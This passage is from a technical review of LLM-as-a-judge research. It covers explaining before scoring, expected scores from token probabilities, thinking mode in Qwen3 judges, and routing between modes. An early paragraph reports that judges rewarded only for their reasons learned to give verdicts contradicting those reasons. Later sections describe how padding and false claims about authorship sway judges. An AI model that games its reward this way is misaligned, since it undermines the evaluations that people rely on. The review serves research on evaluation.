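*R-Align* (2026) similarly reports that training on verdicts alone raised accuracy but didn't fix the mismatch between correct verdicts and the reasons given for them.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that when a judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, its written reasons still supported that verdict 65.8% of the time. A filter that kept only judgments whose reasons support the verdict would therefore let most of these errors through.

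Sun and colleagues' system checks more than consistency and doesn't need human explanations. It scores whether the judge's claims are sound, whether they cover the important differences between the responses, and whether they support the verdict. It then multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so that a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.42, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. When they used this measure to choose training examples for an 8B judge, its average accuracy on two benchmarks was 64.1%, compared with 60.9% when they used only the verdicts. The checks rely on language models, which can also make mistakes.

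A judge's reasoning can be sound and support its verdict without having produced it. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to list good ones and then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Testing whether the reasoning affects the score requires changing or removing the reasoning and checking whether the score changes.

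## Asking for an explanation before the score: the judgment distribution study

The simplest such tests either omit the request for reasoning from the judge's prompt or have the judge give its reasoning after the score. Asking for an explanation first was already common practice by the time researchers ran these tests carefully.

### How explaining first became standard

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained a chatbot partly on another model's choices between pairs of responses. In one version, that model reasoned step by step before choosing. This made its choices more accurate on test comparisons, but it also made the model so confident that the team limited how extreme its probabilities could be before training on them.

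G-Eval (2023), a method for scoring summaries and dialogue, has a model write evaluation steps and puts them in the judge's prompt. Its scores correlated with human ratings much better than earlier automatic measures. But the steps describe the task in general, and the judge doesn't have to explain anything about a particular summary before scoring it, so G-Eval's results are weak evidence that asking for an explanation first improves the scores.

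MT-Bench is a set of chat questions with human preferences between the answers. The 2023 paper that introduced it mainly measured how often an LLM judge agreed with people. In a small side experiment, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes grading mathematics when it first solved the problem itself, and fewer still when it was given a reference answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) call the MT-Bench paper's evidence for reasoning before judging preliminary.

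Later in 2023, Chiang and Lee found that G-Eval's steps didn't always bring scores closer to human ratings. Asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings did help, even when the explanation came after the rating, so the request itself must have affected the ratings.

### Moving the explanation after the score

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) directly tested the order of scores and reasons. Four OpenAI models rated 25 sets of dialogues, each with flaws such as repetition or contradictions, from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). The prompts asked for a score alone, a score followed by reasons, or reasons followed by a score.

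With JSON output, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.13 when asked for only a score, 3.26 with the score first and 5.34 with the reasons first. The first two averages are close, as one would expect. The order hardly mattered for the November 2023 version, which averaged 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

The prompts also contained special rules, such as giving the number of problems more weight than their impact. When the team removed these rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the scores differed less between formats. Writing the reasons first may have helped the judge apply the rules. But the team collected no human ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether 5.34 is more accurate than 3.26. *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation* (Chu, Chen and Nakayama, 2024) reports the same effect, but it shares authors and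 much of its text with this study, so it is hardly independent evidence.

The *BoRP* team did have human labels. Experts scored 700 conversations with a commercial chatbot from 1 to 5, and three Qwen models scored them too, with any reasons limited to one sentence. The table shows each judge's agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), with the correlation in parentheses:

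| Judge | Reasons first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 (0.590) | 0.587 (0.612) | 0.620 (0.623) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 (0.710) | 0.733 (0.737) | 0.697 (0.698) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 (0.476) | 0.564 (0.577) | 0.565 (0.582) |

All three judges agreed least with the experts when they wrote their reasons first. The differences are small for the two Qwen3 judges, and some may be due to chance. Qwen3-Max's best result came from the score-first format, although *BoRP* takes it as confirmation that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning steps.

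Qwen2.5-14B's alpha drops sharply when the reasons come first, while its correlation falls much less. A judge whose scores are uniformly too high or too low gets a lower alpha but not a lower correlation, so part of the drop probably comes from a change in how the judge uses the scale. For GRPO, only the loss of correlation would matter. The *BoRP* team promotes a rival method that predicts scores from a model's internal state, so it has an interest in showing that written verdicts are fragile.

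### What the parser doesn't see

Just after the opening score tag, the judge assigns a probability to every possible next token, including every score on the scale. The judgment distribution consists of the scores' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The parser gets only the score that the judge writes, which is usually the most likely one, and the comparisons so far concern only these written scores.

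Suppose the judge gives essay A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. It gives essay B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. The expected score, the weighted average mentioned earlier, separates them:

E(*s*) = Σ *s* · P(*s* | *x*)

Here *x* is the judge's prompt. Essay A gets 7.4, and essay B gets 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.6. If the judge drew one score for each essay at random, A would beat B 64% of the time and they would tie the other 36%. The judge therefore leans towards A, although the written scores don't show it.

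*TrustJudge* (2025) argues that taking the most likely score turns different distributions into the same number, whereas the expected score preserves more information. The expected score still loses some, since a judge that assigns equal probability to 6 and 8 has the same expected score as one that is certain of a 7.

A scale from 1 to 9 is convenient for this calculation because each score is a single digit. Some models write 10 as two tokens, so on a scale that goes up to 10, the probability of a 1 just after the tag would combine the probabilities of the scores 1 and 10.

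### How much the distribution adds

Wang and colleagues measured the value of the judgment distribution with four judges: GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B. All four are now at least two years old. They tested the judges on 2,985 comparisons from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which all the human raters agreed. A judge got 1 point for preferring the right response, half a point for a tie and nothing for preferring the wrong one.

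The judges used three methods: pointwise scoring from 1 to 9; pairwise scoring, in which they saw both responses and scored each; and pairwise ranking, in which they only named the better one. For the two pairwise methods, the team ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results. The judges used each method with a prompt that asked for a short explanation first and with one that didn't.

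Pointwise accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, was:

| Judge | Most likely score, explained | Most likely score, unexplained | Expected score, explained | Expected score, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Across all three ways of judging, the expected score (or its equivalent for rankings) beat the most likely one in 92 of 120 cases. Each case combines one judge, one way of judging, a prompt with or without explanations, and either MT-Bench or one of RewardBench's four categories. Because the same judges and comparisons appear in many cases, this is weaker evidence than 92 wins in 120 independent tests.

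Nearly all of the gain comes from breaking ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of RewardBench comparisons, and the expected score was right in 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking these ties should add about 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.5), or 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0 points. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied in 35% of comparisons, and the expected score was right in 69% of those. The same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1.

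When Wang and colleagues switched to a finer scale of 1–99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of comparisons, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Perhaps the judge mostly used a few familiar numbers, as GPT-5-mini did in Kim and colleagues' experiments on scales. The finer scale did help when the team rounded the expected score to a whole number. Ties fell from 16% to 3%, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%.

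Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the expected score. The penalty measures how far the distribution extends below its mean:

σ₋ = √E[max(E(*s*) − *s*, 0)²]

The penalty is 0.31 for essay A, which lowers its score from 7.4 to 7.09, and 0.38 for essay B, which lowers its score from 6.6 to 6.22. On RewardBench, subtracting the penalty raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama's from 79.3% to 79.9%. These gains are small, so most of the benefit comes from using the expected score.

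Probabilities also help when a judge's verdict depends on the order of the responses. Suppose a judge prefers essay A with probability 0.9 when A comes first, but prefers B with probability 0.6 when B comes first. Its two written verdicts cancel out, but averaging the probabilities gives A 0.65, so A wins. When Llama-3.1-8B ranked pairs on RewardBench with a tie as a third option, averaging the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

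### Better scores without explanations

When the expected score was used, judges did better without explanations in 30 of the 40 pointwise and pairwise scoring cases. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average with the expected score, but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score.

Nearly all of this gain comes from the small judges. GPT-4o's pointwise accuracy rose by only 0.6 points on RewardBench, and explanations helped it in three of the five pointwise cases (chat, safety and MT-Bench).

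Dropping the explanation also made the small judges much more accurate in RewardBench's reasoning category, where one might expect explanations to help most. With pointwise expected scores, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.9%, and Prometheus-2-7B's from 61.3% to 77.6%. A few sentences of explanation are apparently not enough for a small model to check a solution properly, and they may lead it to a wrong judgment.

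The comparison is slightly uneven, however. When the small judges had to score without explaining, Wang and colleagues started the reply with words such as "Rating A:", so that the next token was the score. After an explanation, the judge had to produce the score without this help. If the code found no score, it recorded the minimum of 1, or a tie in pairwise ranking. Any such failures would make the explained scores look worse for reasons unrelated to judgment.

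### Why an explanation narrows the distribution

Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is that a written explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning and removes much of its initial uncertainty. The judgment distribution was narrower with an explanation in every setting where they report its spread. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise distributions on RewardBench was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without, or about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the 1–9 scale.

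A score's overall probability is a weighted sum over all the explanations the judge might write, as in the earlier formula for verdicts. But the judge writes only one explanation *z*, so the system has access only to P(*s* | *x*, *z*). Suppose the judge might write either of two explanations for essay A. With probability 0.6 it focuses on the unanswered objection, then gives a 7 with probability 0.95 and an 8 with probability 0.05. With probability 0.4 it focuses on the good reasons, then gives a 7 with probability 0.05 and an 8 with probability 0.95.

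Essay A's expected score is 7.41 over both explanations and 7.05 if the judge writes the more likely one. Essay B has the same probabilities but with a score of 6 in place of 8, so its expected scores are 6.59 and 6.95. A still beats B when the judge writes the more likely explanation, but its lead shrinks from 0.82 to 0.10, and a small error could reverse the order.

The uncertainty is still there, but it now lies in which explanation the judge writes. The variance of essay A's score splits into two parts:

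Var(*s*) = E[Var(*s* | *z*)] + Var(E[*s* | *z*])

In the example, the total variance of 0.24 consists of about 0.05 within explanations and 0.19 between them. The distribution after a single explanation shows only the variance within that explanation.

A judge should become more certain when its explanation identifies a real error, so a narrower distribution isn't necessarily worse. The spread alone also doesn't predict how much accuracy a judge loses. The explanation narrowed GPT-4o's distribution by more than half but barely changed its accuracy, whereas Llama's standard deviation fell less, from 0.101 to 0.060, and its accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Perhaps only GPT-4o's explanations were good enough to make up for the lost information.

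Narrowing also can't fully explain why the small judges' most likely scores were less accurate with explanations on RewardBench, since a distribution can narrow without changing its most likely score. Poor explanations or missing scores may explain the rest.

### Where explanations help

A narrower distribution does less harm to a system that uses only the written score. GPT-4o's most likely pointwise score, the kind an ordinary parser reads from a score tag, was slightly more accurate with an explanation than without one, at 85.1% versus 84.0% on RewardBench and 81.9% versus 80.5% on MT-Bench.

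Small judges also needed explanations for pairwise ranking. The table shows accuracy on MT-Bench, in percent, using the probabilities of the verdicts:

| Judge | Ranking, explained | Ranking, unexplained | Pairwise scoring, unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 76.5 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.5 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.4 | 33.4 | 80.9 |

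Without explaining first, Prometheus-2-7B did far worse than chance at ranking pairs of responses. Wang and colleagues think ranking is harder because a judge has to weigh two responses at once, so small models gain more from reasoning than they lose from a narrower distribution. When the same judges scored both responses instead of picking a winner, they did well without explaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing the two scores acts as a kind of intermediate step.

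Intermediate steps didn't always help GPT-4o, though. When it ranked a list of responses, it did better by writing the ranked list directly than by comparing the responses in pairs first. On RM-Bench, another test of judges, its written lists were 69.9% accurate without the comparisons and 62.4% with them.

Wang and colleagues recommend pairwise ranking for large judges and pointwise scoring for small ones, both without explanations. The evidence supports leaving out explanations for small judges. The case is much weaker for GPT-4o, because leaving them out raised its ranking accuracy on RewardBench from 88.6% to 90.5% but lowered it on MT-Bench.

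A good rubric may matter more than either choice. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5 with and without detailed feedback before the score. They sampled five scores per response, averaged them and measured the correlation with human scores:

| In the judge's prompt | With feedback first | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.664 |
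| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.641 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.570 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.422 |

The feedback helped when the prompt had no criteria, perhaps because the judge had to work out what a good response would need, but it made practically no difference when criteria were included. Adding criteria and a reference answer improved the correlation far more than adding feedback did.

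This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' result for the same version of GPT-4o. Asking for an explanation helped slightly with the most likely score but not with the expected score on RewardBench. One might expect it to help there, because their prompt listed general qualities such as accuracy and depth but didn't describe what each score meant. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues used a single explanation per judgment, whereas Yamauchi and colleagues averaged scores from five separate passages of feedback, which restores some of the uncertainty that a single passage removes. The two studies also used different test data and measures, so only a direct comparison could confirm that this is the reason.

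The agreement among the five scores gives this idea some support. If writing feedback simply made the judge more certain, repeated scores should agree more closely. When the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, the scores agreed about equally well with feedback (an alpha of 0.908) and without it (0.912). When it included neither, feedback did make the scores more consistent, raising alpha from 0.833 to 0.896.

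### Newer judges and missing probabilities

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the test on six small open judges, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B. Expected scores usually correlated better with human ratings than the most likely scores. In a system that combined all six judges, the average correlation was 0.31 using only expected scores and 0.26 using only the most likely ones. The advantage of expected scores therefore isn't limited to the judges of 2024. But *JudgeMoE* didn't test explanations, so it doesn't show whether they still narrow the distribution or lower accuracy in newer models.

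Using the distribution requires access to token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. A developer can instead sample several scores and average them, as Yamauchi and colleagues did. When the prompt included criteria and a reference answer, a single score from GPT-4o, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, had a correlation of 0.635 with human scores. Averaging five explained scores raised the correlation to 0.666. The mean also beat the median and the majority vote, which can't give a score between 4 and 5 when the samples are split between the two.

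Sampling is less precise and takes more calls than using the token probabilities, which would give the expected score exactly from a single call. The standard error of the sample average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples, so for essay A, with a standard deviation of 0.49, five samples give a standard error of 0.22. But if the judge writes an explanation each time, the samples also include the variation between explanations, which the probabilities after one explanation don't include.

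For a small judge that scores against a clear rubric, the evidence favours leaving out the explanation and using the expected score just after the opening score tag. If the system can use only one written score, a short explanation is worth testing, especially with a strong judge or a vague rubric. Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt for each way of judging and didn't train a policy on the scores, so a better prompt might help, or the differences in accuracy might matter little in training.

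Their results also come from brief explanations by models that weren't trained to reason at length. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were just as accurate with lower reasoning effort, but they were checking answers against a reference, which takes much less reasoning than judging an essay.

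## Switching a judge's thinking mode on and off: two controlled comparisons

Short explanations often made small judges less accurate, but that may not hold for thinking mode. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can be used to test this because users can turn thinking on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each compare Qwen3 judges on the same pairs of responses with thinking on and off. A judge's size, architecture and weights are the same in both modes, so they can't explain a difference in accuracy.

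Even with thinking off, the judge writes more than a verdict. Zhang and colleagues ask their judge for "a short explanation" with thinking off and "an explanation" with it on. Jayarao and colleagues use the same prompt in both modes, but even without thinking, their 4-billion-parameter judge uses 18 to 30% as much compute on its output as on its prompt, far more than the required `[[A]]` or `[[B]]` would need. Both studies therefore seem to compare a long trace with a short explanation, and neither shows how thinking compares with a bare verdict.

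### What thinking added on RewardBench

Jayarao and colleagues tested their judges on RewardBench's four categories. Chat contains ordinary requests. Chat Hard contains trickier comparisons, including some where the worse response is more eloquent or answers a slightly different question. In Safety, the better response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one. Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The researchers gave the judges every pair of responses in both orders, and random guessing would score 50%.

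The table shows the 4B judge's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the estimated compute, averaged over the categories, relative to the judge without thinking or other help.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
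| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Majority of three verdicts | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, and nearly 90% of that gain came from Chat Hard and Reasoning. With thinking on, the judge used about 1.5 times as much compute as with it off on Chat and Safety, 1.9 times as much on Chat Hard and 2.5 times as much on Reasoning.

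The alternatives, all without thinking, helped less on average. Worked examples, which are comparisons with the right verdicts attached, added 4.5 points. They took a lot of compute because the judge had to read all seven before every verdict. If every comparison used the same examples, a server could avoid most of that compute by processing them once and reusing the result. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points, but the compute estimate leaves out what Claude used to write it.

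Taking the majority of three verdicts added only 0.9 points. Voting corrects errors that vary between attempts, so the judge presumably repeated most of the errors it made with thinking off.

Thinking also turned some right verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the 4B judge was right with thinking but wrong without it in 22.5% of cases, and the reverse was true in 4.0%. On Reasoning, the shares were 16.6% and 1.7%. On Chat, they were 2.7% and 1.8%, so the errors thinking introduced offset two-thirds of those it corrected.

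These shares imply that the judge got 81.6% of the Reasoning comparisons right without thinking, but the main results give 77.1%. The figures may differ because one calculation gives mathematics and code equal weight while the other counts every comparison equally. Thinking adds about 15 points by the first figure and 19 by the second.

### Why a rubric did better on safety

On Safety, the 4B judge scored 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. For the 1.7B judge, the scores were 84.5% and 71.7%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the gap to the task, because judging safety means applying a policy and the rubrics turn that policy into a checklist, with items such as whether the refusal is clear and brief and avoids repeating the harmful content.

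But the rubrics also revealed much of the answer, because the team wrote a separate one for each subset of RewardBench. The rubric for one subset states that "the correct behavior is to refuse dangerous requests", while the rubric for harmless requests that models often refuse requires a response. The hardest part of many safety comparisons is deciding which of these two cases applies, and the thinking judge had to decide that itself.

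A rubric written for a single prompt, like those in the Scale AI experiments, can legitimately contain this information, but a general safety rubric has to cover both kinds of request, so it can't contain it and might well do worse than 95.3%.

The 0.6B judge scored 44.0% on safety with a rubric and 48.1% with thinking, which contradicts the paper's claim that rubrics beat thinking on safety at every model size.

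Rubrics made little difference on Reasoning. They raised the 4B judge's accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered the 1.7B judge's by 2.4, even though the mathematics rubric included an instruction to check that each intermediate step was valid. A judge that writes only a short explanation probably doesn't write enough to carry out such a check. The published results compare rubrics with thinking but don't test the two together, which is unfortunate because a judge that supplies rewards would often use both.

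### What the compute estimate counts

Jayarao and colleagues calculate compute from the number of tokens that the judge reads and writes. If the prompt has *L* tokens and the output has *T*, the main terms of their formulas add up to

compute ≈ N(4 + 2r)d²(L + T)

where N is the number of layers in the model, d is the width of its internal state, and r is the width of its feed-forward layers relative to d. The full formulas also include terms for attention, which grow faster as the text gets longer. The factor in front of (L + T) is the same in both modes, so the ratio between them depends mainly on the token counts.

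If a judge writes 1,000 tokens instead of 200 for a 1,000-token prompt, its output is five times as long. But the total of prompt and output, L + T, rises only from 1,200 to 2,000 tokens, so the estimated compute rises by a factor of 1.7. The "little overhead" in the paper's abstract therefore depends on counting the prompt. When only output is counted, thinking multiplied the 4B judge's compute by 3.6 on Safety and 7.3 on Reasoning.

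The output figure is a better guide to waiting time because a model processes its prompt in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. When a training run has to wait for the judge before each update, this waiting time could matter more than total compute.

The paper lists the same input compute for all three model sizes, which can't be right because a larger model does more work per token. The error should mostly cancel in comparisons of the same model with thinking on and off.

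### How small a judge can be

The smaller judges gained about as much from thinking on average, 10.1 points at 0.6B and 10.3 at 1.7B, but not in the same categories:

| Judge | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| 1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |

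On Chat Hard and Safety, the 0.6B judge did slightly worse than random guessing with thinking both on and off. Chat Hard contains comparisons designed to make the worse response look attractive, so a judge that relies on style can easily fall below 50%. Jayarao and colleagues conclude that a model needs a minimum level of ability to judge reliably, and that thinking doesn't make up for a lack of it.

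Unreadable verdicts are another possible cause. With thinking on, the 0.6B judge failed to give its verdict in double square brackets in 4.3% of Safety comparisons, 7.0% of Chat Hard comparisons and 13.9% of Reasoning comparisons. If the team counted these failures as errors, the judge's accuracy on Reasoning comparisons with readable verdicts was nearly 82%. The 4B judge, with thinking on, failed this way in at most 0.07% of comparisons in any category.

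Thinking can partly make up for a judge's smaller size. The 1.7B judge averaged 77.9% with thinking, close to the 4B judge's 79.1% without it.

### Irrelevant cues and other languages

Xu and colleagues lowered a judge's scores by adding a note that earlier reviewers had disliked an answer. Jayarao and colleagues ran similar tests on 1,000 RewardBench comparisons, and measured how often the 4B judge's verdict stayed the same:

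| Change to the comparison | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the opposite order | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Claim that a response came from Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Claim about the author's gender, refugee status or similar | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Story about the author's volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
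| Padding added to the worse response | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking made the verdicts more stable on average under all six changes, but padding still changed about one verdict in six. On Chat Hard, claims about which model or expert had written a response changed slightly more verdicts with thinking (16.3%) than without (14.3%).

Part of the improvement in consistency follows from accuracy alone. If a judge changes its verdict when the order changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The 4B judge was right 96.1% of the time on Reasoning and wrong 3.9% of the time, so it could change its verdict on at most 7.8% of pairs. This limit holds whether or not a judge's reasoning helps it ignore irrelevant cues.

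Thinking also helped in other languages. On a fifth of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the benchmark, it raised the 4B judge's average from 75.6% to 84.5%. Scores rose in all 23 language versions, with gains ranging from 4.8 points in Simplified Chinese to 13.1 in Persian. The Reasoning category rose by 20.3 points and Chat Hard by 10.9, while Chat stayed at about 94%.

### A broader set of comparisons

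Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and two other benchmarks. The three differ greatly in how much mathematics and coding they contain:

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Mathematics and coding | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 620 | 26% | 50% college-level knowledge, 24% other reasoning |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 48% | 27% chat, 25% safety |
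| RewardBench 2 | 1,763 | 10% | 28% staying on topic, 27% factual accuracy, 26% safety, 9% precise instructions |

Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding on all three benchmarks, and these gains were also the cheapest for their size. Safety and knowledge gained little, and in some cases accuracy fell. Over the team's evaluation data as a whole, accuracy and token use were:

| Judge | No thinking | Thinking | Tokens with thinking, relative to without |
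|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 19.1 |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 6.3 |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 6.4 |

Here the 4B judge with thinking clearly beat the 8B judge without it. With thinking off, doubling the judge's size barely improved its performance.

Zhang and colleagues read individual judgments and identified three patterns in when thinking helps. One is that it helps when a verdict requires checking something. In one comparison, the task was apparently to find how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. There are seven multiples of 7 up to 50, and 49 contributes a second factor, so the answer is 8. Without thinking, the judge preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, even though that response missed the extra factor. With thinking, the judge did the calculation and chose the right response.

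Thinking is redundant when the difference between two responses is obvious. One response attributed Mars's red color to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge chose the iron oxide response with thinking on and off, so the trace only added tokens.

Thinking can also make judgments worse by introducing irrelevant considerations, according to Zhang and colleagues. In their example, a multiple-choice medical question, the judge without thinking preferred the response that chose option D, the correct answer. With thinking, it focused on which tuning fork is best for testing a patient's vibration sense, concluded that the answer should be option I, and preferred the other response.

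This last example looks at least as much like a lack of knowledge as like overthinking. The judge seems to have been unable to identify the correct option, and a longer trace left more room for arguments in favor of the wrong one. Without thinking, the judge's choice wasn't well informed either, since it was based partly on the amount of detail. Missing knowledge would explain why thinking helps so little on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, because longer thinking lets a judge recheck a calculation but not look up a fact. The examples illustrate the three patterns, but they don't show how common each one is.

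### Choosing the mode for each comparison

If thinking often changes nothing, a system can save compute by using it selectively. Zhang and colleagues train a router, a small network that chooses the mode for each comparison before the judge sees it. The router's input is an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's content) of the prompt and the two responses. Its basic objective is to

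maximise E[r(z, a, l)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here *z* is the prompt with its two responses, *a* is the chosen mode and *l* is the label that marks the better response. The reward *r* is 1 if the judge's verdict in that mode matches the label and 0 otherwise. The ratio *c* is the number of tokens used relative to judging without thinking, and the budget *C* is the limit on its average. With a budget of 3, the average judgment may use up to three times as many tokens as one without thinking.

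The 4B results from Jayarao and colleagues suggest how much routing can save. If a system turned thinking on only for Chat Hard and Reasoning, and the four categories were equally common, average accuracy would be 88.5%, compared with 89.7% for thinking every time. The average output would take about 3.5 times as much compute as without thinking, instead of 4.9 times. In practice, chat comparisons aren't labelled as hard in advance, so the router has to be trained to recognise the hard ones.

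A router trained on one mix of comparisons may choose badly on another. Zhang and colleagues' method, RACER, therefore optimises for the worst case among mixes that don't differ too much from the training data. In practice, it gives comparison *i* a weight proportional to

exp((r̄ − rᵢ)/τ)

where r̄ is the average reward in the batch and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With τ at 1, the value in the benchmark tests, a comparison that the judge gets wrong counts e, or about 2.7, times as much as one it gets right. RACER can also give extra weight to expensive comparisons, which makes it less likely to exceed its budget on new data. The team switched this option off for the benchmark tests.

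The clearest results come from a pair of 8B judges outside the Qwen3 family. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged without a reasoning trace, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The random router used reasoning as often as RACER did, but chose the comparisons at random.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Relative tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| Random, same rate as RACER with a budget of 2 | 73.0% | 2.4 |
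| RACER, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.1 |
| Random, same rate as RACER with a budget of 3 | 76.1% | 3.2 |
| RACER, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.9 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.1 |

With a budget of 2, RACER came within a point of the accuracy of the judge that always reasoned, while using about half as many tokens. With a budget of 3, it was slightly more accurate than that judge. This is possible because reasoning makes some correct verdicts wrong, and a good router turns reasoning off in a few of those cases. RACER also used fewer tokens than the random router at the same rate of reasoning, so it must have tended to turn reasoning on for comparisons that needed shorter traces.

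RACER's lead over other learned routers is smaller. With a budget of 4, it beat the best of three earlier methods by 0.6 to 1.1 points on the Qwen3 judges. At two of the three judge sizes, it also used more tokens than that method, which may account for some of the difference.

Asking the judge itself whether it needed to think didn't work. The Qwen3 judges answered yes for more than 99% of comparisons, so the system used thinking mode almost every time.

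### Why the gains and costs differ

The same 4B model gained 10.5 points from thinking in Jayarao and colleagues' tests and 4.5 in Zhang and colleagues'. Model size can't explain this difference, and it explains little of the variation within each study. Jayarao and colleagues found gains of about 10 points at every size they tried. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 1.7B judge gained the most, but the 8B judge gained more than the 4B.

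The mix of comparisons explains the gap better. Jayarao and colleagues give their four categories equal weight, so the two in which thinking helps most make up half the average. If half the comparisons were about safety, a quarter were ordinary chat and a quarter were reasoning, the same category results would give a gain of only 6.8 points. JudgeBench also has many knowledge questions, which Jayarao and colleagues didn't test separately. The prompts and sampling settings differ too, so the mix may not explain the whole gap.

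The two studies largely agree where their categories overlap. Both find that thinking brings large gains in mathematics and code and small gains on safety, where it added 3.5 points for Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge and 0.1 for their 1.7B judge. They differ mainly on chat. Zhang and colleagues put ordinary and tricky chat comparisons into one domain, which would hide a large gain on the tricky ones.

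The two studies' compute figures for the 4B judge also agree when only output is compared. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens that the judge generates and report a ratio of 6.3, which is within the range of 3.6 to 7.3 that Jayarao and colleagues report for output compute. The figures for the 1.7B judge don't agree. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 19.1, while Jayarao and colleagues report 2.7 to 9.2. Harder problems may have led this small model to write much longer traces.

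None of these categories is much like grading an essay against a rubric. Thinking may well help with grading, because checking whether an essay answers an objection it raises takes some verification, and resisting a polished but weak argument resembles Chat Hard. But assessing how persuasive an argument is doesn't involve a calculation that the judge can redo, so the gains in mathematics are a poor guide to how much thinking would help with that assessment.

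### Reading the candidate's reasoning

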